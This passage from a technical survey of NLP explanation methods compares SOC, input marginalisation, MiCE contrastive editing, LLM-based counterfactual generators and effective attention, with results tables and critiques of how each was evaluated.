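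Jin and colleagues used 20 samples, which means 40 runs of the classifier for each phrase if the software doesn't reuse results. A binary tree for a 20-word sentence has 19 phrases longer than one word. Scoring these and the 20 words takes 1,560 runs, in addition to running the language model. Plain occlusion needs 21 runs to score just the words.

### How well the scores matched two yardsticks

The original experiments used three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), Yelp reviews, and TACRED, in which the classifier identifies the relationship between two people or organisations in a sentence. Jin and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, on each dataset. They set the context size $N$ to 10.

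They used two yardsticks. Word correlation compares a method's word scores with the coefficients of a linear bag-of-words model, a separate classifier that gives each word one fixed weight and ignores word order. Phrase correlation compares phrase scores with the sentiment ratings that people gave to phrases in SST-2. The results for BERT were:

| Method | SST-2, words | SST-2, phrases | Yelp, words | TACRED, words |
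|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.697 | 0.798 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.718 | 0.798 |
| Contexts taken from the corpus | 0.522 | 0.474 | 0.729 | 0.532 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.297 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.378 | 0.765 |

On SST-2, SOC performs much better than GradSHAP, and its lead over occlusion is even larger. On TACRED, occlusion comes close to SOC with a small fraction of the computation. The differences are also smaller for the LSTM, where the word correlations on SST-2 are 0.723 for SOC, 0.702 for GradSHAP and 0.649 for occlusion.

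Word correlation, however, favours methods that average over contexts, such as SOC, over methods that describe a single sentence, such as occlusion, even if both measure the classifier accurately. A bag-of-words model gives "interesting" the same weight in every sentence, and that weight will probably be positive. If BERT reacts to "not interesting" as in the example, occlusion's score of −0.6 correctly describes what happens when "interesting" is removed from that sentence, but word correlation counts it as an error and SOC's 0.35 as a success.

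Results from the method that takes contexts from the corpus support this suspicion. This method also averages over contexts but has no trained sampler. Its word correlations are higher than SOC's in four of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, and reach 0.909 for the LSTM on Yelp. Its phrase correlations are much lower than SOC's, which suggests that the language model is worth using mainly for longer phrases that seldom recur in the corpus.

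Phrase correlation doesn't rely on a linear model, so SOC's lead of 0.663 to 0.599 is better evidence in its favor. But phrase correlation measures agreement with people, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. BERT classified 92% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, so its responses to phrases may be close to people's, but they aren't necessarily the same.

Jin and colleagues also tested directly whether unusual inputs can distort a method's scores. The simplest way to score a phrase on its own is to give the classifier only that phrase. They trained an LSTM on the usual reviews plus isolated words with their labels reversed. It classified whole sentences as accurately as before, but the simple method's word correlation fell to −0.38. SOC's stayed above 0.60 because it keeps the phrase surrounded by words. Kernel SHAP gives a lot of weight to texts with only one word left, so the same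 training might distort its scores too, but Jin and colleagues did not test this.

### An average is not an explanation of one sentence

Another result fits Jin and colleagues' view that SOC mainly describes a classifier's average behaviour. When they averaged the scores over all 2,210 SST-2 test sentences before calculating the correlations, Occlusion's word correlation for BERT rose from 0.223 to 0.295 and GradSHAP's from 0.507 to 0.544. SOC's scores are already averages across contexts, so averaging them across sentences barely changed its correlation, from 0.627 to 0.628.

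The Sampling and Occlusion paper argues that the hierarchy makes these average scores useful for explaining individual predictions. A positive score for "interesting" would be a poor explanation of a negative review, but beside a strongly negative score for "not interesting", it shows that the classifier's output changes when "not" is added. Someone who looks only at the word scores may conclude that "interesting" made the review more favourable.

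In the parameter tests, both correlations rose with the number of samples. They also rose with window size at first and then levelled off, which Jin and colleagues attribute to words rarely interacting with distant words. Sampling neighbours worked much better than replacing them with padding. But these results are a weak guide to the best window for explaining a particular prediction, because a yardstick with one fixed value per word cannot show when SOC has averaged away something important about the actual sentence.

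In a further study, people saw BERT's predictions on SST-2 with explanations from SOC, SCD, ACD and GradSHAP, and ranked the explanations by how much each would make them trust the model. SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked highest. These rankings are evidence that people find the explanations plausible, but they don't show whether the explanations are faithful to how the model makes its predictions.

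### Long documents

The language model causes a different problem. Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Extend and Explain* that a good language model will replace neighbouring words with similar ones, because it can see the phrase and the rest of the text. SOC then varies the context less than its definition suggests, and its scores move back towards those of plain occlusion. This should matter less in short reviews than in long medical records. SST-2 sentences average about 20 tokens, so replacing a ten-word window leaves the language model little of the original text to use, while almost all of a long medical record remains.

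Stremmel and colleagues developed the Masked Sampling Procedure, an alternative that takes less computation for such records. It divides a document into blocks of ten tokens, masks each block with a probability of 10%, and runs the classifier on the masked text. After many runs, it compares the predictions made when a given block was masked with those made when it was not. Every run provides information about every block, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the length of the document.

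A comparison of the new procedure with SOC used hospital discharge summaries with a median length of 1,430 tokens. The new procedure masked each block about 100 times, which takes about 1,000 runs. SOC with 100 samples needs 200 runs per block, or 28,600 for the 143 blocks of a typical summary. Two clinicians judged whether 400 blocks from each method were informative for a diagnosis, without knowing which method had chosen which block. The new procedure found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as SOC and ran up to 100 times faster.

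The rival method is faster because of its design. The clinicians' verdict is harder to interpret, because a block can be medically informative without having influenced the classifier, and because the comparison comes from the rival method's developers. Still, SOC is too slow to be a good choice for documents this long.

### Sampling the word itself

SOC makes the neighbouring words realistic but still puts padding where the phrase was. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object that this gives the classifier off-distribution inputs. In their example, a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding reduced the probability to 0.890, although the comma has no bearing on the film's quality.

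Their method, input marginalisation, leaves the neighbours alone and replaces the word being scored. BERT suggests candidates $\tilde{x}_i$ for the gap, and the method averages the classifier's probabilities, weighting each candidate by its likelihood:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i}).$$

The score is the difference in log-odds between the original prediction and this average. To save time, the method skips candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. For a single missing word, the average corresponds to the conditional expectation in SHAP's original definition, with probabilities from BERT.

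Kim and colleagues tested input marginalisation on SST-2. It gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when words were replaced with padding. They also replaced the highest-scoring words one by one with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the prediction fell. Input marginalisation did best, with an average area under the curve of 0.497, against 0.528 for padding (lower is better), but they did not test SOC.

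In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second result but argued that the test favours input marginalisation, because BERT chooses the replacement words in both the method and the test. When they changed the test to delete words instead, input marginalisation came last of four methods, with 0.473 (lower is better), and scoring each word by deleting it came first, with 0.424. The changed test favours the deletion method, because both delete words.

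They therefore used tests that don't favour either method in this way. In one, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from every text, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell to 74.6% with deletion and 76.2% with input marginalisation, so deletion identified the important words slightly better. The differences were not statistically significant when they removed 20% or 30% of the words, or when they filled the gaps with BERT's replacements. Across their tests, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deletion.

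They also identified a flaw in the method itself. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of $q$, the averaged prediction consists mostly of the original prediction, and the difference in probability is

$$(1-q)\bigl[p(y \mid x) - \bar{p}_{\text{other}}\bigr],$$

where $\bar{p}_{\text{other}}$ is the average over the other candidates. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979. The difference therefore cannot exceed 0.021, even if every other word would reverse the classifier's decision. The scores of such words stayed near 0 when Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random ones. BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset, so this affects many words.

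SOC avoids this flaw because it always removes the phrase, however predictable it is. The padding may also do less harm than Kim and colleagues feared. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word reduced a classifier's accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, whereas deleting about half the words, as LIME does, reduced it by 16 to 26 points. Replacing the missing words with BERT's suggestions slightly improved LIME in their retraining tests. Padding should therefore affect SOC most when it scores long phrases. Jin and colleagues also considered sampling a replacement for the phrase itself, but found no evidence that it improved the results.

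### Using SOC scores to retrain a classifier

SOC has also been used to change classifiers. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT classifiers that gave too much weight to words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". One classifier labelled a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech. Before any correction, the 20 words with the highest average SOC scores included "mosques", "islam" and "muslim". They also included "nitrous" and "nihon", perhaps because the tokenizer splits these into pieces that also occur in racial slurs.

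Kennedy and colleagues took a list $S$ of 25 group identifiers from the most heavily weighted words in a linear classifier. They then added a penalty to BERT's usual training loss $\mathcal{L}'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2.$$

The penalty pushes the SOC score of each identifier towards 0, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Because a SOC score is an average over contexts, the classifier can still react to an identifier combined with an insult even if the identifier's score is 0. Deleting the identifiers from the data would remove the information they carry.

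They trained the classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well each classifier detected hate speech in new texts from the same source. To count false positives, they also collected *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers, and assumed that none of them was hate speech. They used 12,500 articles for Gab, and 5,000 for Stormfront with a shorter list of identifiers. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

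| Training method | Gab, F1 | Gab, news accuracy | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Identifiers deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty cut misclassified news articles from about 2,800 to about 1,200 and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the identifiers had a similar effect on the news articles but lowered F1 by more than four points, mostly because the classifier missed more hate speech. The weaker SOC penalty improved both measures. On Stormfront, where ordinary BERT already did well on the news articles, the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

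After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by SOC score. The training directly reduced that score, so the drop is not independent evidence of success. Results on the news articles are better evidence because the training did not apply the penalty to them.

To reduce computation, Kennedy and colleagues used only 5 samples and a window of 5 during training, instead of the 20 and 20 they used for analysis. Each pass through the Gab data still took nearly 20 minutes, compared with 5 minutes without a penalty and about 13 with the occlusion penalty. Sampling therefore added about 7 minutes per pass. It also raised F1 by 1 to 2.5 points when the two penalties achieved similar news accuracy.

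Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later reran the experiments with the original code in *Reproducibility Report*, and the advantage over the occlusion penalty did not hold in every case. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty again improved on ordinary BERT, raising F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and news accuracy from 70.5% to 74.6%, though all four figures were lower than the originals. On Stormfront, news accuracy was slightly lower with the stronger penalty (90.9%) than with ordinary BERT (91.9%).

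Purohit and colleagues also tried a new Twitter dataset, on which the SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4. The occlusion penalty reached 69.1 without any sampling. They didn't have time to repeat the SOC runs as often as they wanted, so small differences mean little. Penalising an explanation score appears to help on some datasets, but the evidence for choosing SOC over plain occlusion is weak.

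Both penalties also need someone to list the words in advance. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the list is incomplete. They trained classifiers to detect misogynous tweets and tested them on artificial sentences built around words for women, half of them hateful. Their main measure was the AUC within the sentences that mention a given term, which is the probability, as a percentage, that the classifier ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one. Ordinary BERT scored 71.0, and the SOC penalty raised this to 78.1. When they removed only "woman" and "women" from the list of 24 identifiers, the score with the SOC penalty fell to 68.6.

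Their own method, entropy-based attention regularisation, needs no list. It uses the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which determine how much the new vector at position $i$ takes from position $j$. For each token, it calculates the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij},$$

which is high when the token draws on many others and low when it draws on only a few. The training loss rewards high average entropy in every layer, so that the classifier relies less on isolated words. This raised the AUC to 80.1.

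The new method also kept the F1 score for misogynous tweets in the ordinary test set at 70.8, close to BERT's 70.2, while the SOC penalty reduced it to 60.5. Kennedy and colleagues found no comparable loss on Gab, so the size of the gap may depend on the data or the settings. The SOC penalty was still slightly better at separating harmless sentences that contain a given term from hateful sentences that use a different term for women, with an AUC of 76.6 against 75.2. However, its results varied much more from run to run.

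## How MiCE finds a small edit that changes the prediction

MiCE changes some of the words in a text until the classifier assigns another label. The differences between the two versions are the explanation. SHAP and SOC instead score the words of the text.

### Contrastive questions and contrastive edits

Research in philosophy and psychology has found that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, called the contrast case. Ross and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer "the drawer". The answer isn't "on the bed" because a pillow case there is in use, and it isn't "in the laundry hamper" because a pillow case there is dirty.

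Edits to the question can supply the same information. Deleting "not" makes "on the bed" the right answer, and changing "clean" to "dirty" makes "in the laundry hamper" the right answer. A classifier with only two labels has just one possible contrast case, so the choice of contrast case matters most for classifiers with many labels.

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a text of $N$ tokens, $y_p = f(x)$ the original prediction and $y_c$ a different label. A contrastive edit is a mapping

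$$e: (x_1, \dots, x_N) \mapsto (x'_1, \dots, x'_M) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x)) = y_c.$$

An edit can insert and delete words, so the new text can have a different length. This definition would allow replacing a favourable review with an unrelated hostile one. Ross and colleagues therefore also want edits to be small, so that people can see what mattered, and fluent, so that the label doesn't change merely because the new text is off-distribution.

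Contrastive edits resemble adversarial examples, which are small changes meant to cause a classifier to make a mistake. Unlike adversarial examples, which must preserve the true label, contrastive edits may change it, because their purpose is to show what the classifier responds to.

### Stage 1 trains a language model to write towards a label

MiCE's edits come from T5, a language model that Google trained to fill gaps in text. Left to itself, T5 fills a gap with words that suit the context, so a favourable review would tend to stay favourable. Stage 1 trains it to take account of a label as well. For each training text, the procedure is:

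1. Choose a share of the tokens to mask, at random between 20% and 55%.
2. Mask the tokens with the largest gradient attributions for the label. Neighbouring masked tokens form a single gap.
3. Put the label in front of the text.
4. Train T5 to restore the missing words.

Suppose a negative training review reads "A dull film with awful acting". If "dull" and "awful" have the largest gradients, MiCE masks them and gives T5 the label "negative" and the text "A ... film with ... acting". The label helps T5 predict the missing words, so it learns to use labels. The label would help little if "film" and "with" were masked instead.

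The labels can be the true ones or the classifier's own predictions. Ross, Marasović and Peters tried both and got edits of almost the same size, so someone without labelled data can use the classifier to label suitable texts. Their code page, *Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, provides trained editors for the three tasks in their paper. Any other task needs a new editor.

### Stage 2 searches for the edit

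In stage 2, MiCE keeps the editor's weights fixed and applies the editor to the text to be explained. It masks the tokens with the largest gradients, puts the contrast label in front of the text, and has T5 generate 15 versions. The classifier then scores each version. Ross and colleagues used the classifier's second most probable label as the contrast label in their experiments.

Masking too few tokens may leave the editor unable to change the label, while masking too many makes the edit larger than necessary. MiCE uses binary search to choose the share of tokens to mask, between 0% and 55%, starting at 27.5%. If at least one of the 15 versions gets the contrast label, it tries 13.75% next, and otherwise it tries 41.25%. After four steps, it has narrowed the share to within about 3.4 percentage points. The smallest mask it can try covers about 8 tokens of a 230-token review, but the final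 edit can be smaller than the mask because T5 can put most of the original words back.

If no version gets the contrast label, MiCE keeps the three versions with the highest probability of that label and starts another round from each of them. This is a beam search with a width of three. The search runs for at most three rounds and stops once it finds an edit that changes the label. If it finds several, Ross and colleagues report the smallest.

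The number of texts that the editor writes in one round is

$$b \times s \times m = 3 \times 4 \times 15 = 180,$$

where $b$ is the number of versions in the beam, $s$ the number of steps in the binary search and $m$ the number of samples at each step. The first round starts from one text, so it needs only 60. A search that uses all three rounds therefore needs 420 generated texts and 420 runs of the classifier, plus one gradient calculation per starting text in each round.

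Kernel SHAP can easily use more classifier runs than MiCE, but it does not generate text, which is usually much slower than classifying it. Ross and colleagues report that MiCE takes about 15 seconds on average for a film review of about 230 tokens.

### How often MiCE succeeds, and how large the edits are

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three tasks. IMDB consists of film reviews with two labels, and their version of 20 Newsgroups sorts online posts into six topics. RACE is a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages, in which MiCE edits only the passage. For each task they trained a classifier based on RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT. They used three measures:

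- Flip rate is the share of texts for which MiCE finds an edit that produces the contrast label.
- Minimality is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the number of words in the original. Lower is better.
- Fluency compares how hard it is for T5 to guess each word of the edited text from the rest with how hard this is for the original. A ratio of 1 means that the two are equally predictable.

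The table gives flip rate and minimality for the full method and for versions that change or omit Stage 1.

| Stage 1 | IMDB, flip rate | IMDB, minimality | Newsgroups, flip rate | Newsgroups, minimality | RACE, flip rate | RACE, minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masks, predicted labels | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.992 | 0.261 | 0.915 | 0.331 |
| Gradient masks, true labels | 1.000 | 0.185 | 0.992 | 0.271 | 0.945 | 0.335 |
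| Random masks, predicted labels | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.968 | 0.378 | 0.799 | 0.440 |
| Random masks, true labels | 1.000 | 0.302 | 0.965 | 0.370 | 0.801 | 0.440 |
| No training | 0.995 | 0.360 | 0.941 | 0.418 | – | – |

MiCE nearly always finds an edit, but some of its edits are larger than "minimal" suggests. On average, it changes about one word in six in a film review and one in three in a RACE passage. With so many changes, a reader would have trouble working out which ones affected the answer.

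The full method's fluency ratios lie between 0.966 and 0.981, so by this measure the edited texts are about as natural as the originals. But T5 both generates the edits and is used to measure their fluency, and a language model may predict text in its own style more easily. Such a bias would produce values slightly below 1.

On IMDB, even an untrained T5 changes the label 99.5% of the time. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the search, which tries so many versions that one is likely to work. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that the editor is good. Training mainly makes the edits smaller.

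Another experiment shows that this improvement comes from the labels. Without labels in either stage, the average minimality on IMDB was 0.369, no better than with no training. Supplying the contrast label only during the search gave 0.362, which is only slightly better, because the editor had not been trained to use the label. Supplying labels only during training gave 0.327. Using them in both stages gave 0.173. The flip rate was at least 0.994 in all four cases.

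### Doing without gradients

The versions trained with random masks still used gradients to choose masks during the search. Even so, the flip rate on RACE fell from 0.915 to 0.799, and it might fall further if the search masks were also random.

Occlusion is a better substitute than random choice. In 2022, Team move37's *Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, a modified version of the original code, added a masker that ranks words by their occlusion scores for the predicted label. The masker gives all the pieces of a word the same score and puts punctuation last. The team calls this "SOC-inspired", but it does not sample neighbouring words.

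The masker works in both stages, so the procedure can run without gradients. This requires one extra run of the classifier per token for each text in the beam. For a 230-token review, that adds 230 runs to the first round, which otherwise needs 60. The project shows that the gradients can be replaced, but it is not good evidence that the edits stay as small without them.

### Comparison with human edits

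Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with human edits. They took IMDB reviews that other researchers had rewritten to reverse the true label, and kept the 76 whose rewrites also changed their classifier's prediction. MiCE changed the prediction for all 76.

| | Minimality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 0.149 | 1.01 |
| MiCE edits | 0.179 | 0.949 |

MiCE's edits and the human edits are similar in size, but they mostly change different words. On average, MiCE changed 29.8% of the original tokens that the human editor changed.

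A low overlap is not necessarily a fault, because the human editors wanted to change what the review said about the film, while MiCE only has to change the classifier's output. If the classifier relies on words that people consider unimportant, a faithful edit should differ from a human one. The overlap could also be low because there are many ways to reverse a review. For example, "not interesting" becomes favourable if someone changes "not" to "very" or "interesting" to "boring". The comparison cannot distinguish between these two causes.

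### From single edits to a pattern in the data

An edit can suggest why a classifier made a mistake. In one RACE passage, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane. Mark then thanks him for "those two trips", explaining that he means his first and his last. The classifier answered that Mark had gone up twice. After MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks" and rewrote the end of the conversation, the classifier correctly answered "only once". Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might check whether the classifier has trouble with non-literal language. One edited passage can't establish that it does.

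For film reviews they went further and looked for a pattern across many edits. In one enthusiastic review, changing the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the prediction negative, though all the praise was still there. To find out whether this was typical, they selected the edits that changed at most 5% of the words, which left 902 of the 5,000 reviews. For each token $t$ they calculated

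$$\frac{p_r(t)}{p(t)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p_i(t)}{p(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is how often the token occurs in the original reviews, and $p_r(t)$ and $p_i(t)$ are how often it occurs among the removed and inserted tokens. A high ratio means that MiCE removes or inserts the token more than its ordinary frequency would suggest. They left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. The highest ratios belonged to these tokens:

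| Change of label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a rating, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text. The evidence that ratings matter is good, since they appear in all four groups and a rating alone changed the label of the enthusiastic review. How often the classifier relies on them is less clear, because the 902 reviews are those with the smallest edits and so over-represent predictions that depend on a few words. The editor was also trained on IMDB reviews, and may insert a low rating because negative reviews often contain one. Changing only the rating in a random sample of reviews and counting how many predictions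 change would measure the classifier's reliance directly.

MiCE can expose such a shortcut even when the original text doesn't contain it, because it can insert new words. Ross and colleagues also tried this on a classifier they had deliberately given a bug.

### Why the edit may not be minimal

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits are not strictly minimal. An edit is strictly minimal if no part of it would be enough to produce the contrast label. MiCE doesn't check this, and some of its edits contain changes that look unnecessary. To move a post about baseball and football stadiums from the recreation topic to "alt", it changed the New York Football Giants to the New York Football Atheists, which makes sense because the only "alt" group in the dataset is about atheism. But it also changed the year of the team's move from 1958 to 1977, which probably had nothing to do with the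 label.

For an edit with ten separate changes, a full check would require the classifier to label 1,022 partial versions, not counting the original and the full edit. Undoing the changes one at a time would take only ten runs and would remove some unnecessary changes, but it would miss cases where several changes are unnecessary together.

The search can also miss smaller edits. It masks tokens in order of their gradients, so masking a word with a small gradient also means masking every word ranked above it. And because T5 samples its versions randomly, a suitable mask can fail by chance. If each version has a 10% chance of changing the label, all 15 fail about 21% of the time, and the search moves on to a larger mask. Running MiCE again may produce a different edit.

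T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in texts with 15% of the tokens missing. MiCE removes up to 55%, and T5's output then sometimes breaks down, typically after the 28th gap. Ross and colleagues reduce the number of gaps by merging those separated by only one or two tokens, so T5 may also rewrite tokens that the gradients did not select. If the output still breaks down, they keep the usable part, restore the original words elsewhere and continue from the three most promising results.

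An edit proves only that the classifier gives the new text a different label. It doesn't prove that each changed word mattered, or that the same change would alter the label of another text.

### A multilingual version

The original MiCE code depends on AllenNLP, a software library that its developers no longer maintain. In a Chilean master's dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, Benoit Cea (2026) rewrote the code with current libraries and extended it to other languages under the name MMiCE. MMiCE uses small versions of T5 and its multilingual counterpart, mT5, and trains only a small number of additional weights.

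MMiCE changed the classifier's prediction for every review in a sample of 1,000 from IMDB, and for more than 99% of a set of Chilean tweets labelled "hate" or "no hate". Benoit Cea also reports that MMiCE's IMDB edits are smaller than MiCE's, with a minimality of 0.146 using T5 and 0.133 using mT5, against 0.173 for MiCE. But this comparison does not show which method makes smaller edits, because MMiCE counts changed characters and MiCE counts changed words. Turning 7/10 into 4/10 changes one character out of four, but a whole word. MMiCE also explained a BERT model, while MiCE explained a RoBERTa-large model.

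The reported gain in speed is similarly uncertain. MMiCE took about 44 seconds per review, roughly 29 times faster than the 1,254 seconds the original code took when Benoit Cea ran it. But Ross and colleagues had reported about 15 seconds for the original code on their own equipment.

The dissertation's other contribution concerns classifiers that can assign several labels at once. One of its datasets consists of 42,000 Spanish radiology reports, each of which may mention lung nodules, condensation, cysts or any combination of these. Such a classifier has no single alternative label to aim for, so MMiCE picks one finding and tries to reverse the classifier's decision about it. It ranks the tokens by

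$$a_i = -\sum_{j} \frac{\partial f_Y(x)}{\partial x_{ij}},$$

where $f_Y$ is the score for the chosen finding $Y$ and $x_{ij}$ is the $j$th number in the embedding of token $i$.

Across six settings, this ranking produced an average flip rate of 99.2%, compared with 96.0% for the usual one. Most of the difference comes from one setting, where the flip rate rose from 85.6% to 99.7%. Benoit Cea did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The reason for the gain is unclear, because the sum measures the response to raising every number in a token's embedding by the same amount, which does not correspond to removing or replacing a word. Cea also explains the ranking inconsistently. In one part of the dissertation, the words that most support the finding come last in the masking order, but in another, the method masks those words.

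Benoit Cea also tried choosing among edits with MAUVE, which compares the distribution of the edited texts with that of the originals, hoping this would suit specialised language better than counting changes. Selecting with MAUVE gave the most natural tweets when the labels were in Spanish and the least natural when they were in English, and it brought no consistent benefit on the radiology reports. No radiologist assessed the edits.

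### Generators that use general language models

Some methods rewrite texts without using the classifier. Polyjuice, from 2021, is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on sentences paired with versions that people had changed in a particular way, such as by adding a negation. Madsen and colleagues class it as a black-box method because it doesn't need access to the classifier's gradients. The user has to run the classifier afterwards to see whether the label has changed.

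In Benoit Cea's test on IMDB, Polyjuice rarely changed the classifier's prediction. The dissertation gives a flip rate of 0.03%, which would be less than one review in a sample of 1,000, so the true figure may be 3%. Polyjuice also changed almost the whole text. However, it was built to work on sentences, and IMDB reviews are much longer, so this is not a fair test of it.

More recent generators ask a large language model to write the edit. FIZLE asks for a minimal change that would alter the label. CGG also lists the quarter of the words that an attribution method ranks as most important. Causal What-Ifs has the language model review and revise its own edit. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares these three with a new method, which tests each edit on the classifier and tries again until one produces the target label. Each new attempt uses feedback, which can be the classifier's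 confidence, a list of important words or a written critique from the language model.

They explained BERT classifiers for film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and sentence pairs (SNLI). In SNLI, the classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and the generator may edit either sentence. These are the flip rates with LLaMA3.3-70B, the largest of the three language models they tried:

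| Generator | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 0.924 | 0.416 | 0.402 | 0.534 |
| CGG | 0.887 | 0.526 | 0.307 | 0.271 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.922 | 0.636 | 0.372 | 0.420 |
| iFlip, written feedback | 0.996 | 0.900 | 0.566 | 0.680 |

Checking with the classifier and trying again clearly helps. Basic retrying also needs only the classifier's predicted label, so unlike MiCE as published, it works when someone can only query the classifier. But a large language model still fails on about a third of SNLI hypotheses, which are single short sentences.

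The extra flips can also require larger changes. Wang and colleagues measure how similar in meaning the edit is to the original, with 1 as the maximum. On AG News, iFlip with written feedback scored 0.527, compared with 0.707 for FIZLE and 0.694 for CGG. The comparison did not include MiCE, and similarity in meaning can't be converted into a share of changed words, so the results don't show whether a general language model makes better edits than a small editor trained for the task.

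In a user study, three people rated edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale. For overall satisfaction, iFlip scored 5.13, FIZLE 2.93 and CGG 2.67. With so few raters and articles, these scores only roughly indicate which edits people like.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the feedback contributes, using the smaller model OLMo2-7B. They compared giving the words SHAP ranked most important, giving randomly chosen words, and trying again without feedback.

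| Feedback | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
| Random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
| SHAP's top words | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.760 |

Words chosen by SHAP did better than random ones only on AG News, and only by 0.008. Wang and colleagues think this is because the language model often rephrases whole sentences instead of changing the specified words. But specifying the most important words rather than the least important ones reduced the amount of editing by 11% on average. This fits the MiCE experiments, in which repeated attempts produced most of the flips and better masks mainly made the edits smaller.

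## How hidden token attribution traces words through the layers

Hidden token attribution (HTA) measures how self-attention mixes the words of a text. After several layers, the vector at the position of a word such as "interesting" also contains information from other words. A line between two words in a diagram of layer 8's attention therefore connects two vectors that each mix information from the whole text.

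Brunner and colleagues found that researchers often ignored this mixing. Some drew attention diagrams with words at both ends of each line. Others added up the attention a position received over several layers, although the position's contents change from layer to layer. Before measuring the mixing, Brunner and colleagues asked whether attention weights can serve as explanations at all.

### Attention weights are not unique in long texts

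The smaller BERT has 12 attention heads in every layer. For position $i$, a head calculates a weight $a_{ij}$ for each of the $n$ positions and outputs

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,t_j,$$

where $t_j$ is a transformed version of the hidden state at position $j$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The vectors $t_j$ lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, because each head reduces the hidden states to 64 numbers. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors must be combinations of the others, and different weights can then produce the same output.

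Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 2, and so do 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The rest of the network therefore receives the same number whether the middle token gets 40% or 60% of the attention.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 rules out some alternatives, but Brunner and colleagues prove that infinitely many remain in general when the text has at least two more tokens than the head dimension, which for BERT means at least 66 tokens. With 100 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 35 independent directions without affecting the output. The proof shows that a weight can be large without affecting anything that follows, but not that BERT's own way of calculating weights could have produced these alternatives for the same text.

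Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect. Let $A$ be the matrix of weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the vectors $t_j$. The left null space of $T$, written $\mathrm{LN}(T)$, contains every change to the weights that leaves the output the same. Effective attention is

$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}\,A.$$

In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These values add up to 0.86 rather than 1, so they are no longer proportions, and in other cases some can be negative.

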